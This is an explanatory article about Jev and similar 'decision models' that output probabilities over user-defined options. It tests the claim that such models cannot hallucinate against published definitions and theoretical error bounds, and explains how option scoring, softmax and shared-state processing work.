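# AI models that output probabilities instead of text, and whether they reduce hallucination

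## What are these models, and what is claimed for them?

A decision model is an AI system that takes a text or some data, a question about it and a list of possible answers from the user, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The best-known example is Jev, which the San Francisco company TypeSafe AI released on 15 September 2026 for use inside ordinary software. The company promised that Jev "can't" hallucinate. In AI, hallucinating roughly means presenting a false or unsupported statement as true. It is the most familiar fault of the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

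Other companies followed within weeks. Kerner (2026), in *Decision models like Jev handle what SQL rules cannot*, listed new decision models from AWS (Amazon's cloud business), OpenAI and Cloudflare by mid-October. *Decisions*, OpenAI's guide to its service, describes much the same job as Jev's: checking conditions, selecting from fixed options, and scoring text and images against a rubric. Researchers also moved quickly, and Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed 28 papers that appeared between 19 and 24 September alone.

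TypeSafe calls these "System One models", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The programmer Simon Willison prefers "decision models", as he explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (2026). An LLM is a large language model, the kind of model Jev is supposed to replace.

### Tokens, language models, transformers and classifiers

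A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand. Given the text so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

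After the words "The customer is asking for a", the distribution might put 0.70 on "refund" and 0.10 on "reply", and spread the rest thinly over all other tokens (these numbers are made up). The software running the model draws one token from the distribution, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes a new distribution for every token, but the user usually sees only the tokens drawn. The 0.70 is the chance that "refund" comes next in the text, which may differ from the chance that the customer wants a refund.

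Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list with a weighted mix of other tokens' lists, so the list for a pronoun, for instance, can include information from the noun it stands for. A final step converts the lists into the output, which in a language model is a score for every token in the vocabulary.

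Developers can replace that final step. A classifier sorts inputs under labels, such as "spam" and "not spam", so it needs only one score per label and no repeated sampling. Many classifiers are transformers too. Rašić (2026), in *Analyzing Jev, a new AI model*, points to the BERT family, which developers use to sort text, not write it. Such models are much faster and cheaper than language models, but developers have to train them for each task and retrain them to add a label.

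A decision model removes that last task. Its user describes the labels in words and can change them with every request. Tang and Zheng treat this as one of three distinguishing features of decision models. The second is that the model can take several separate questions about the same data at once. The third is that the probabilities themselves are the output, meant for other software to act on, whereas many programs that use a classifier keep only the top label. Tang and Zheng say none of these features is entirely new, since small models that score labels supplied with the request existed before Jev.

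### One support ticket

*What is Jev?* (2026), from Jevals, an independent site that benchmarks Jev, records a real request about a support ticket. A customer writes that a third payout this week has bounced with the error PAYOUT_REJECTED, that two contractors need their money by Friday, and that the company's status page shows nothing wrong. The ticket and the sender's name and plan make up the state, which is the data that the questions are about.

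A Choice question asks for one option from a list. Here the question was which team should handle the ticket, and the options were billing, technical, account and sales, each with a short description. Jev gave billing a probability of 0.97. The probabilities of the listed options always add up to 1, even when none of the options fits, so Jevals advises users to add an "other" option.

A Noul question asks for the probability that the answer is yes. (The name is short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution for a single yes-or-no event.) For the two Noul questions in the request, Jev gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needs a reply today and 0.07 that the customer is asking for a refund.

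A Score question places the state on an ordered scale. Here the scale measures the customer's frustration, from calm (0) through mildly annoyed (1) and frustrated (2) to angry (3). Jev assigned a probability of 0.66 to "frustrated" and returned a score of 2.34. The score is the expected level, which is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability. Nearly all of the remaining 0.34 must therefore have gone to "angry", since 2 × 0.66 + 3 × 0.34 = 2.34.

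Ordinary code then acts on the model's output. In the site's sketch, the program sends the ticket to the billing queue and moves it to the front if the probability of needing a reply today is above 0.9. This ticket's probability is 0.89, so the program does not move it to the front. Copes (2026), in *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*, calls Jev "a smart `if` statement" for this reason. Code could already branch on whether an order total is above 100, and with a decision model it can also branch on whether a message is angry.

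Jev answers the four questions in parallel and separately, according to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation, so the refund answer does not affect the frustration answer. The company advises users to ask questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds. For a startup pitch, users would ask separate questions about market size, feasibility and differentiation, then combine the scores with their own formula.

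Jevals also gave the same questions to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google language model, as a text prompt. Gemini wrote four short lines with the same answers as Jev: billing, yes, frustrated and no. Gemini took 1.38 seconds and Jev took 0.45. A program would still have had to extract the answers from Gemini's text, which is TypeSafe's main complaint about using language models for such work. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty et al., 2026) makes a similar case with the example of a customer who was charged twice. The support desk needs a team, a level of urgency and a yes or no on the refund, none of which requires prose.

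### What TypeSafe claimed at launch

Diogo Almeida, TypeSafe's chief executive, founded the company in 2024 with Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng. He previously worked at OpenAI, using human feedback to train language models to follow instructions, according to a conference profile, AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). TypeSafe came out of secrecy with $40 million in seed funding and on 9 October announced another $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to TypeSafe AI's *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026).

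In the launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) says that models have been superhuman at chat for years and asks why they have not led to more automation. His answer is that the industry built its models for human readers, while software needs something else. He claims a new architecture as part of a "new stack entirely focused on automation". TypeSafe has not published a description of the architecture. Tang and Zheng could report only the company's statement that Jev is "neither small nor an LLM", and they note that the training data are also secret.

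Almeida also claims that Jev produces all its answers in parallel, in a single query, whereas a language model has to generate tokens in sequence. He bases his claims about speed and price mainly on this difference. He puts Jev's response time at 70 to 500 milliseconds, against 3 to 329 seconds for leading language models. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output; he says language models cost $0.20 to $10 per million input tokens and about five times as much for output. Ferreira (2026), in *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*, relayed the headline claim that Jev is 193 times faster and 445 times cheaper.

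Almeida concedes that he cannot prove the price is unsubsidized, and that his staff generally ran the published tests from laptops on the West Coast, where the service also runs. The choice of language model for comparison matters more, because Jev's advantage over a small, cheap one can be slight. Jevals compared Jev with six language models and measured median times of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds for Jev and 0.53 to 2.21 seconds for the others. A thousand decisions cost between $0.029 and $0.043 with Jev, and between $0.023 and $1.50 with the language models.

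The training method is called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, or RLCD. Reinforcement learning is training by reward. Developers reward language models for text that human raters prefer, or for output that a program can check. Almeida says the resulting models tend to be overconfident, even when a user asks how sure they are. In his view, a model that is right 95% of the time cannot automate a task if it gives no warning of the other 5%. RLCD is meant to provide that warning. According to AI Engineer's summary, its goal is calibration, which means that answers with a stated probability of 80% turn out correct about 80% of the time.

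Almeida says that on quick judgements Jev has "similar levels of intelligence" to existing language models. TypeSafe's evidence for this was weak. Tang and Zheng point out that the company published no results on public benchmarks and instead scored Jev against the average answer of two leading models. This test measures agreement with those models, so Jev would score higher by repeating their mistakes. Deußer and colleagues knew of no systematic evaluation on public benchmarks when they wrote *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), and they assembled one from 37 public datasets.

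TypeSafe has since offered a customer's results, which AI Engineer reports. The recruitment company Jack & Jill uses Jev to score 6,000 candidates per job and passes the best 2,000 to a second model. In a trial on 150 jobs, Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet. The language model it replaced, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, kept 93.9%, a statistical tie, at more than eight times the token cost. Willison had written in September that he hoped nobody would use Jev to rank job applicants, because a bare number can hide bias and comes with no reasons to examine.

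The two remaining claims are easy to confuse. The first is that Jev never makes a type error, which is an output of the wrong kind, such as a paragraph or the name of a fifth team when the program expects one of four. Almeida calls such errors mathematically impossible because the user defines the possible outputs in advance, and he invites sceptics to find a single counterexample. His reasoning is good, since a system that can only divide probability among four names cannot return a fifth.

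The second claim is that Jev "can't" hallucinate. Almeida says this in the same sentence in which he admits that Jev gives up generating text, and that seems to be his only reason. His comparison of the two kinds of model lists hallucinations as a kind of generated text, alongside chat responses, code and refusals, which would mean that a model that generates no text can't produce them.

### Three properties that need not go together

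Observers disagree about what kind of model Jev is. Jevals says it is not an LLM. Willison calls it a variant on the usual LLM format, and Rašić guesses that it is a close relative of LLMs but more like BERT. *Bongard* (2026), a paper on training models of this type, cites Hume, an outside analyst who inferred from the behaviour of TypeSafe's service that Jev has a "decoder-only backbone", the usual transformer layout for chatbots.

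Some of this disagreement comes from confusing three separate properties. "Not a language model" means that the system does not write text token by token. "Not a transformer" describes the architecture of the network inside it. "Outputs probabilities" describes what the user gets back. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two, as the first three rows of the table show.

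| System | Not a language model | Not a transformer | Outputs probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-style classifier that returns only the winning label | Yes | No | No |
| Recurrent network (an older design, without attention) that writes text | No | Yes | No |
| Chatbot model whose provider also shows the token probabilities | No | No | Yes |
| Simple statistical spam filter that returns a percentage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
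| Jev | Yes | Undisclosed | Yes |

The open imitations of Jev that Tang and Zheng catalogue have architectures that are just as varied, though they all do roughly the same thing. Laya and Open-Jev are built on relatives of BERT. JevLite adapts Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, and reads off the probabilities of the permitted answers directly. this-that-model-1.0 uses a hybrid design that replaces part of the usual attention with a variant that needs less computation.

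Even the first property depends partly on how people use the model. Willison describes jevchat, a program by Kyle Pena that writes replies by repeatedly using Jev to choose the next symbol. Willison calls it a "terrible" chat model.

The support ticket quotes an error message, which the technical team's description covered, but it also reports failed payouts, which billing's description covered. If a software bug had caused the failed payouts and the ticket belonged with the technical team, Jev's answer would have been false, even though it was on the list, in the right format, and had a probability of 0.97. Would that be a hallucination, or only a mistake? How often are Jev's answers right when it gives them 0.97? Would a language model restricted to the same four team names have done any worse? If a support desk replaced one with the other, would fewer tickets go to the wrong team?

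## What counts as a hallucination?

Whether the misrouted ticket would be a hallucination depends on the definition, and researchers use several. The broadest comes from a lecture that Adam Kalai of OpenAI gave at MIT in March 2026. According to the lecture notes, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), he defined a hallucination as "false information that a language model outputs". Taken literally, this excludes the misrouted ticket because Jev is not a language model, but it would cover the ticket if it applied to AI models in general.

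OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses the word almost as broadly. It compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. OpenAI calls the share of wrong answers the "rate of hallucination", so every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, but declining to answer does not.

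In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a narrower definition of hallucination as a confident wrong answer, where "confident" means only that the model expressed no doubt. "I'm not sure, but maybe billing" would not count, even if billing was wrong. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of those papers' first authors. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work.

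### Contradicting the source and contradicting the world

Early research on hallucination dealt with tasks such as summarization and translation, where the model is supposed to stick to a source text. Suppose a language model summarizes the payout ticket. If it writes that the payout went through, it contradicts the ticket, which is an intrinsic hallucination. If it writes that the contractors live in Lisbon, which the ticket neither confirms nor refutes, that is an extrinsic hallucination, even if it happens to be true.

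*Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* classes both as "faithfulness" hallucinations, as distinct from "factuality" hallucinations, which contradict the real world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of the second kind in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong answer.

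The same paper uses "extrinsic" for statements that contradict the training data or the outside world, which is close to what others call factuality. Its example of an intrinsic hallucination comes from asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. The error is intrinsic because the question itself contains the word, which shows that the right answer is 1.

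None of these definitions requires the output to be prose. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) describes hallucinations in structured output, such as code and software diagrams. A diagram can follow the notation perfectly and still count as a hallucination if it contains a hierarchy that the model made up.

### Confabulation

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) singles out one type of error, called confabulation. A confabulated answer is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. When asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a language model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Systematic failures of reasoning, and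 common misconceptions that the model repeats every time, are different problems with different causes.

Arbitrary answers vary, so Farquhar and colleagues detect them by asking again. They sample ten answers to a question and group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They then calculate the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

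$$H = -\sum_k P(C_k)\,\ln P(C_k)$$

In the simplest version, $P(C_k)$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If all ten answers mean the same thing, $H$ is 0. If six are G12C and four are G12D, $H$ is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. A high value suggests a confabulation.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, this measure scored 0.79 at telling wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy calculated from the wording, without the grouping, scored 0.69. The method can't detect an error the model makes consistently, because ten identical wrong answers also have an entropy of 0.

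A decision model's options already stand for different answers, so they don't need grouping, and the formula works directly on their probabilities. Jev gave billing 0.97. If it divided the other 0.03 equally among the remaining three teams, the entropy was 0.17, against 1.39 for an even split among all four. Jev is also fairly consistent. Tang and Zheng cite a test in which only 4 of 510 labels changed when researchers repeated the same requests. So if billing was the wrong team, the error was probably a consistent mistake, which repeated sampling doesn't reveal, rather than a confabulation.

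Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They repeat the question with other wordings, instructions and sampling settings, and call the error a confabulation if every version gets a wrong answer with no expression of doubt. If any version gets the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion", after a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", although they know it was Noah. By this definition the sotorasib error is a semantic illusion, since the model sometimes got it right.

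The distinction between illusions and confabulations is useful because a better prompt may fix an illusion, whereas a model that confabulates lacks the knowledge and needs outside information or more training. However, the label depends on how many rewordings of the prompt the tester tries, since one more might produce the right answer and show that a supposed confabulation was an illusion.

### Why a model trained on true text still produces falsehoods

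Kalai and colleagues prove that removing every false statement from the training data would eliminate an obvious cause of hallucination but not all hallucinations. Their proof concerns base models, which are language models that have completed only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to imitate a large body of text. They argue that a model that generates valid statements must implicitly be able to tell them from invalid ones, so a model that is bad at this will also generate errors.

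A finite set of plausible texts is divided into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The training text follows a probability distribution $p$, which gives errors zero probability. The model learns its own distribution $\hat p$. Its error rate, $\text{err} = \hat p(\mathcal{E})$, is the probability that it generates an error.

Next comes a test called Is-It-Valid. Half the test items are valid texts drawn from $p$, and half are errors picked at random, each with the same chance. The task is to label every item as valid or not. Any base model can serve as a judge here without more training: the rule is to label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. The share of items that this rule gets wrong is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

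$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid texts. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

The bound follows from the two ways of failing the test:

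- The rule may label some errors valid. The model gives each of these a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so they make up at least as large a share of its own output as of the errors in the test.
- The rule may reject some valid texts. A calibrated model generates texts below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training distribution. The valid ones can fill at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the model's output, because each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Errors must fill the rest.

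Adding the two amounts gives the inequality. The factor of 2 appears because valid texts and errors each make up half the test.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid replies to wrong ones is about 0.005. If a model mislabels 10% of the test items and $\delta$ is 0.01 (both invented figures), its error rate must be at least 2 × 0.10 − 0.005 − 0.01, or about 18%.

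Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. It rewards a model for giving high probability to the training text, and if $\delta$ were large, the model could do better just by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down.

### Facts that appear once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can reliably give only those that appear in its training text. To estimate how many are missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 5% of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, about 5% of her future sightings will probably be of species she has never seen before. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how often facts that never appeared will come up. A base model imitates the training text, so it still states birthdays for people whose birthdays were missing from it, and those dates are nearly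 always wrong.

The formal result covers facts that are random and unrelated to each other. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \varepsilon_N$$

The singleton rate, $s$, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term is a margin for sampling error, $\varepsilon_N = (6\ln N + 35)/\sqrt{N}$, which is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.005 for a billion. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in a very large training set, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

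Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a similar bound for a setting without questions or the option of saying "I don't know". Their example is posts about who ate what for lunch, and where. If half of these posts appear only once in the training data, about half of what a calibrated model generates about lunches will be false. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, so the theorem gives no reason for a model to invent them. Language models are notorious for inventing them anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

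Even if TypeSafe's claim that Jev is calibrated is true, the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper doesn't imply that Jev must hallucinate, because the paper uses "calibrated" in a different sense. In Kalai and Vempala's sense, a calibrated model generates each kind of information about as often as it occurs in natural text. TypeSafe's claim is about how often Jev's answers are right. Kalai and Vempala point out that calibration on multiple-choice questions is not the kind they study.

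### How far the theory reaches

Several assumptions are unrealistic, such as error-free training data and test questions from the same distribution as the training questions. These mostly favour the model, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates without them. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes the work as "entirely theoretical".

The restriction to base models matters more, because developers train chatbots further after pretraining and can teach them to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator, would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that hallucinations persist in finished products largely because most tests give no credit for that reply. In the version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy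 incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues therefore deny that hallucination is an inherent deficiency of language models.

The Nature paper also does not define hallucination precisely, and uses an abstract set of errors instead. This makes the theorem general, but the mathematics does not distinguish a hallucination from an ordinary mistake.

*Innovation* (2026) notes a further limit. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a fact is whatever the distribution of documents contains, so a model that learned from Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) instead studies what an algorithm could generate if it were allowed to hallucinate at a given rate. It ranks collections of languages by difficulty, from those that an algorithm can generate with a finite number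 of errors to those that no algorithm can generate at any rate of hallucination. Both papers are about open-ended generation, which has little in common with choosing among four teams.

Kalai and Vempala say that their bound has "nothing to do with" the transformer architecture, and Kalai and colleagues say that theirs doesn't rely on next-word prediction. The proofs use only the probabilities that a model gives to texts, however it computes them, so replacing the transformer wouldn't remove these bounds from a model that still learns by imitating text.

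A different architecture could still reduce other errors. DeepSeek-V3 receives DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters in the word hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the answer right. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, and think other architectures or training methods might reduce them.

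Could a model escape by choosing from a list? Kalai and colleagues have a theorem for multiple choice with exactly one correct option:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$$

$C$ is the number of options, or the smallest number if it varies between questions. $\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ is the lowest error rate that any model of a given design could achieve on the Is-It-Valid test, using the best threshold for that model. The bound has no calibration term. If the best possible model of some design mislabels 10% of the items and each question has four options, at least 15% of the probability must go to wrong answers on average.

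For example, suppose a very simple model receives only the last two words of a sentence and has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Its input is "out of" both times, so it can't distinguish the sentences, and its average error rate is at least one half. Both options are valid phrases, and the model can't invent anything because it only chooses between them.

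The theorem can't be used to calculate a figure for Jev, because TypeSafe has not disclosed the design. The theorem also defines error rate as the average probability placed on wrong options, which can differ from how often the top option is wrong. But it shows that a fixed list gives no general protection from error. Kalai and Vempala, however, know of no clear statistical argument that a model must contradict a source it has been given, because in principle one can check each statement against the source. Most questions to a decision model are about such a source, so how often it gets them wrong has to be measured.

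### Four kinds of failure

Dividing failures by whether a fixed list of answers can prevent them is more useful for comparing decision models with language models. The table assumes that the payout ticket should go to the technical team.

| Failure | Example | Does a fixed list prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid output | The model names an "escalations" team, which doesn't exist, or returns a paragraph | Yes |
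| Invented content | The model writes to the customer about a refund policy that the company doesn't have | Yes, in the model's own output |
| Wrong valid answer | The model chooses billing, with a probability of 0.55 | No |
| Wrong valid answer with high confidence | The model chooses billing, with a probability of 0.97 | No |

The list makes invalid output impossible. Cornelißen (2026), in *Jev*, an article for the German site KIberblick, reports that TypeSafe says this itself in a note to its chart, explaining that the figure of zero type errors follows from the enforced format and is not a measurement. Tang and Zheng point out that language models can have the same guarantee if the software running them blocks every token that would break the format.

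Invented content is also impossible as long as the user writes the options, but many programs will get them from elsewhere. If a language model drafts five possible replies to a customer and a decision model picks the best, the customer may still receive a refund policy that the language model invented.

The boundary is less clear for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a program uses the model to check whether the customer has threatened legal action, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 although the ticket contains no threat. The program then records a threat that nobody made. If a language model wrote "the customer is threatening to sue" in a summary of the ticket, that would be a clear example of extrinsic hallucination. The decision model has given a high probability to the same false claim, and the only difference is that the user supplied the words.

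A model may give a valid but wrong answer because it misreads the ticket, because the list lacks the right answer, or because it misunderstands the options. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) found that decision models sometimes follow an option's name and ignore the user's definition of it. According to the paper, the guarantee covers only "where a decision can land".

There is no natural probability at which a wrong but valid answer becomes a high-confidence one. A sensible threshold is the probability above which the user's program acts without asking a person. The support desk might have a person check the ticket at 0.55, so the error would do little harm, but it probably wouldn't have anyone check at 0.97. Kim and colleagues make roughly the same distinction between expressing uncertainty and hallucinating, except that here a number takes the place of "I'm not sure".

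The probability is useful only if it is reliable, and *Jev-IDS* (2026), a network security study, warns that the format doesn't guarantee this. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found frequent high-confidence errors on some kinds of question among the five decision models it tested. Even a perfectly calibrated model would make some confident errors. If it routes 10,000 tickets, each with a probability of 0.97, about 300 will go to the wrong team.

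### Two readings of "can't hallucinate"

In the narrow sense, to hallucinate is to produce invented content. Almeida seems to mean this, and in this sense the claim is true of Jev's own output. The claim is also not trivial. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that included invented cases. A model that can only choose among the cases on a user's list could not have invented them.

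Neely (2026), in *TypeSafe AI Jev*, accepts this reading but thinks it proves little. If a model can return only a fixed set of labels, he writes, "no hallucinations" becomes "close to a definitional guarantee" rather than a research breakthrough. He doesn't object to the approach, and expects companies to get reliability by narrowing what their models can do. But he worries that a model that doesn't output text leaves no written reasoning to inspect, which matters where the law requires an explanation.

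On the broad reading, a confident wrong answer is a hallucination whatever its form. Cornelißen takes this view and says that Jev rules out type errors but not hallucinations. He argues that a model can consistently choose the wrong value from a list, and that the software that receives the value won't detect the error because the format is correct. He still sees an advantage, since a program can handle a well-formed wrong answer with a calibrated probability more easily than text it sometimes can't read.

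The published definitions mostly fit the broad reading. They are based on whether an output is false or unsupported, and some also on whether the model expressed doubt. The misrouted ticket would be a hallucination at any probability by OpenAI's usage, and at 0.97 by Kim and colleagues' definition. The public is likely to understand the word broadly too. Kahan (2026) presented the claim to readers of the Israeli news site ynet under the headline *בלי הזיות* ("Without hallucinations"), although the summary below it refers only to drastically reducing them.

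An old-fashioned spam filter can't hallucinate on the narrow reading either, since it only returns "spam" or "not spam", but it can still send an important message to the junk folder.

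## How does such a model arrive at its probabilities, and is Jev a transformer?

TypeSafe has not explained how Jev calculates its probabilities, but other developers have published the designs of similar models. After sending Jev 10,000 test requests, Hume (2026) proposed a design for it in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*. In that design, the model processes the state once, processes each question with its options in a separate branch, and then converts the result into probabilities.

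### From a ticket to a probability

In a simpler version of the earlier example, the ticket about the failed payouts can go to one of three teams: billing, technical or account. A transformer splits the ticket into tokens and passes them through its layers. Most chatbots use a causal transformer, in which attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. Hume explains that this limits what information each token can use, but doesn't require the model to process the tokens one after another. Because the model has the whole ticket from the start, it can process all the tokens together in the first layer, then all of them in the second, and so on.

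The question and its options then pass through the same layers, where attention lets their tokens use information from the ticket. If the user asks several questions, each gets its own branch. Tokens in a branch can use information from the ticket and their own question, but not from the other questions.

A model that answers each question alone can't check that its answers agree. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), which describes a way of getting such probabilities from existing language models, cites research that found Jev inconsistent across logically linked questions.

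At the end of a branch, the network has a list of numbers that represents the question in light of the ticket. The last step, the readout, turns this list into a score for each option. In a simple readout, every option has a list of weights. The model multiplies each number by the matching weight and adds up the products. Real lists often contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the list is (2, 1), and the weights are as follows (all invented), the scores are 5, 3 and 1:

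| Option | Weights | Score $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | (2, 1) | 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 | 148.4 | 0.87 |
| Technical | (1, 1) | 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 | 20.1 | 0.12 |
| Account | (0, 1) | 2×0 + 1×1 = 1 | 2.7 | 0.02 |

The last two columns show the softmax calculation, which uses the same formula that a language model applies to its whole vocabulary. The three exponentials add up to 171.2, and 148.4 divided by 171.2 is 0.87. (The rounded probabilities add up to 1.01.) In this method, called an option readout, the probabilities of the listed answers come directly from the network's internal result, and the model generates no text.

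*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* uses the same formal description, with one score per option and a softmax over the options. Even an untrained network with random weights would therefore never make a type error.

Only the differences between scores affect the result. Billing scores 2 points higher than technical, so it is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. Scores of −5, −7 and −9 would give the same probabilities, so if low scores meant that no team was suitable, the user couldn't tell from the probabilities.

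The probabilities also depend on which other options are listed. If the user adds a payments team and it scores 4, billing falls from 0.87 to 0.66 and payments gets 0.24, even though the ticket is the same. Billing would still be 7.4 times as probable as technical if the model scores each option independently. Among the open imitations in the *AnyJev* report, LLM2Jev does this, while the similarly named llm2jev puts all the options in one prompt. Hume thinks that Jev's options interact before it chooses. If so, adding a team could also change the ratio between billing and technical.

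A conventional classifier learns its weights for "billing" during training. A decision model can't do this, because its options arrive with each request. Tang and Zheng found eight open models whose developers or testers had described how the models score options instead. Several label the options A, B, C and so on, then use only the scores that a language model gives those letters as the next token. Laya places a marker token at each option and scores the final list of numbers that the model computes for that marker. Open-Jev averages the lists for all the words in the option's name and definition, then scores the average.

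Jev accepts up to 255 options per question. According to Tang and Zheng, TypeSafe describes a two-stage procedure for long lists, in which the model scores the options independently and then makes an explicit choice. None of the papers they reviewed tested how this affects the ranking or the probabilities.

The other question types need little extra machinery. For a yes-or-no question, one score is enough, with

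$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

which is the softmax for two options when the score for "no" is fixed at 0. A score of about 2.1 would produce the 0.89 that Jev gave for the customer needing a reply today. For a Score question, the levels of the scale can serve as the options.

Choice and Score answers also come with a "confidence" value. AI Engineer describes it as a summary of how concentrated the probabilities are, so 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 would get a higher value than 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If so, it adds no evidence that the answer is right, because it is calculated from the probabilities.

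### Why there is no loop, and what sharing the state saves

A decision model doesn't need to generate tokens one at a time, as a language model does, because its answer isn't text. It processes the input, outputs the scores and stops. Ordinary code then puts the scores into the format the program expects.

Language models also perform this first stage, called prefill, which ends with a score for every token that could come next. A language model of the same size on the same hardware would therefore produce its first set of scores about as quickly as the decision model produces its answer. The decision model saves time by skipping everything after prefill, so its speed alone is not evidence of a new architecture.

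A model that stops after prefill cannot write out intermediate steps, which are sometimes useful. DeepSeek-R1, for example, could count the Ds in DEEPSEEK because it first wrote out the letters. According to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026), TypeSafe warns in its documentation that Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic. Tang and Zheng also cite earlier research in which language models did worse at some tasks when they had to answer without intermediate steps.

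A further saving comes from processing the state only once. As a causal transformer works through a text, it can keep the intermediate results for each token in a store called the key–value cache. Later tokens never change these results, so every question can use the same copy. If the state has $S$ tokens and each of $Q$ questions has $L$ tokens, the numbers of tokens to process are

$$\text{separate requests: } Q(S + L) \qquad\qquad \text{shared state: } S + QL$$

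For a customer history of 5,000 tokens and 50 questions of 60 tokens each, the model processes 253,000 tokens if it rereads the history for every question, and 8,000 if it reads the history once, which is about 32 times fewer. The saving in time is usually smaller, because the model still has to use the whole state when it processes each question's tokens.

Tang and Zheng report measurements by Yu and Yao, who built Visual Jev, an open decision model for images. With 32 questions about each image, processing the image once and sharing the result cut the time per question 8.9-fold compared with asking one question after another. Much of that gain came from running the questions at the same time, since the gain was 3.4-fold over a version that also did this but reprocessed the image for each question. Sharing also raised peak memory use and made a single question slower.

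The evidence for Jev itself is less direct. TypeSafe AI says in its documentation that extra questions barely change the response time. In one study that Tang and Zheng cite, asking Jev for all 17 labels of a contract took a median of 1.22 seconds, compared with 1.15 seconds for one label. The researchers warned that network delays and other overhead might explain why the two times were so close.

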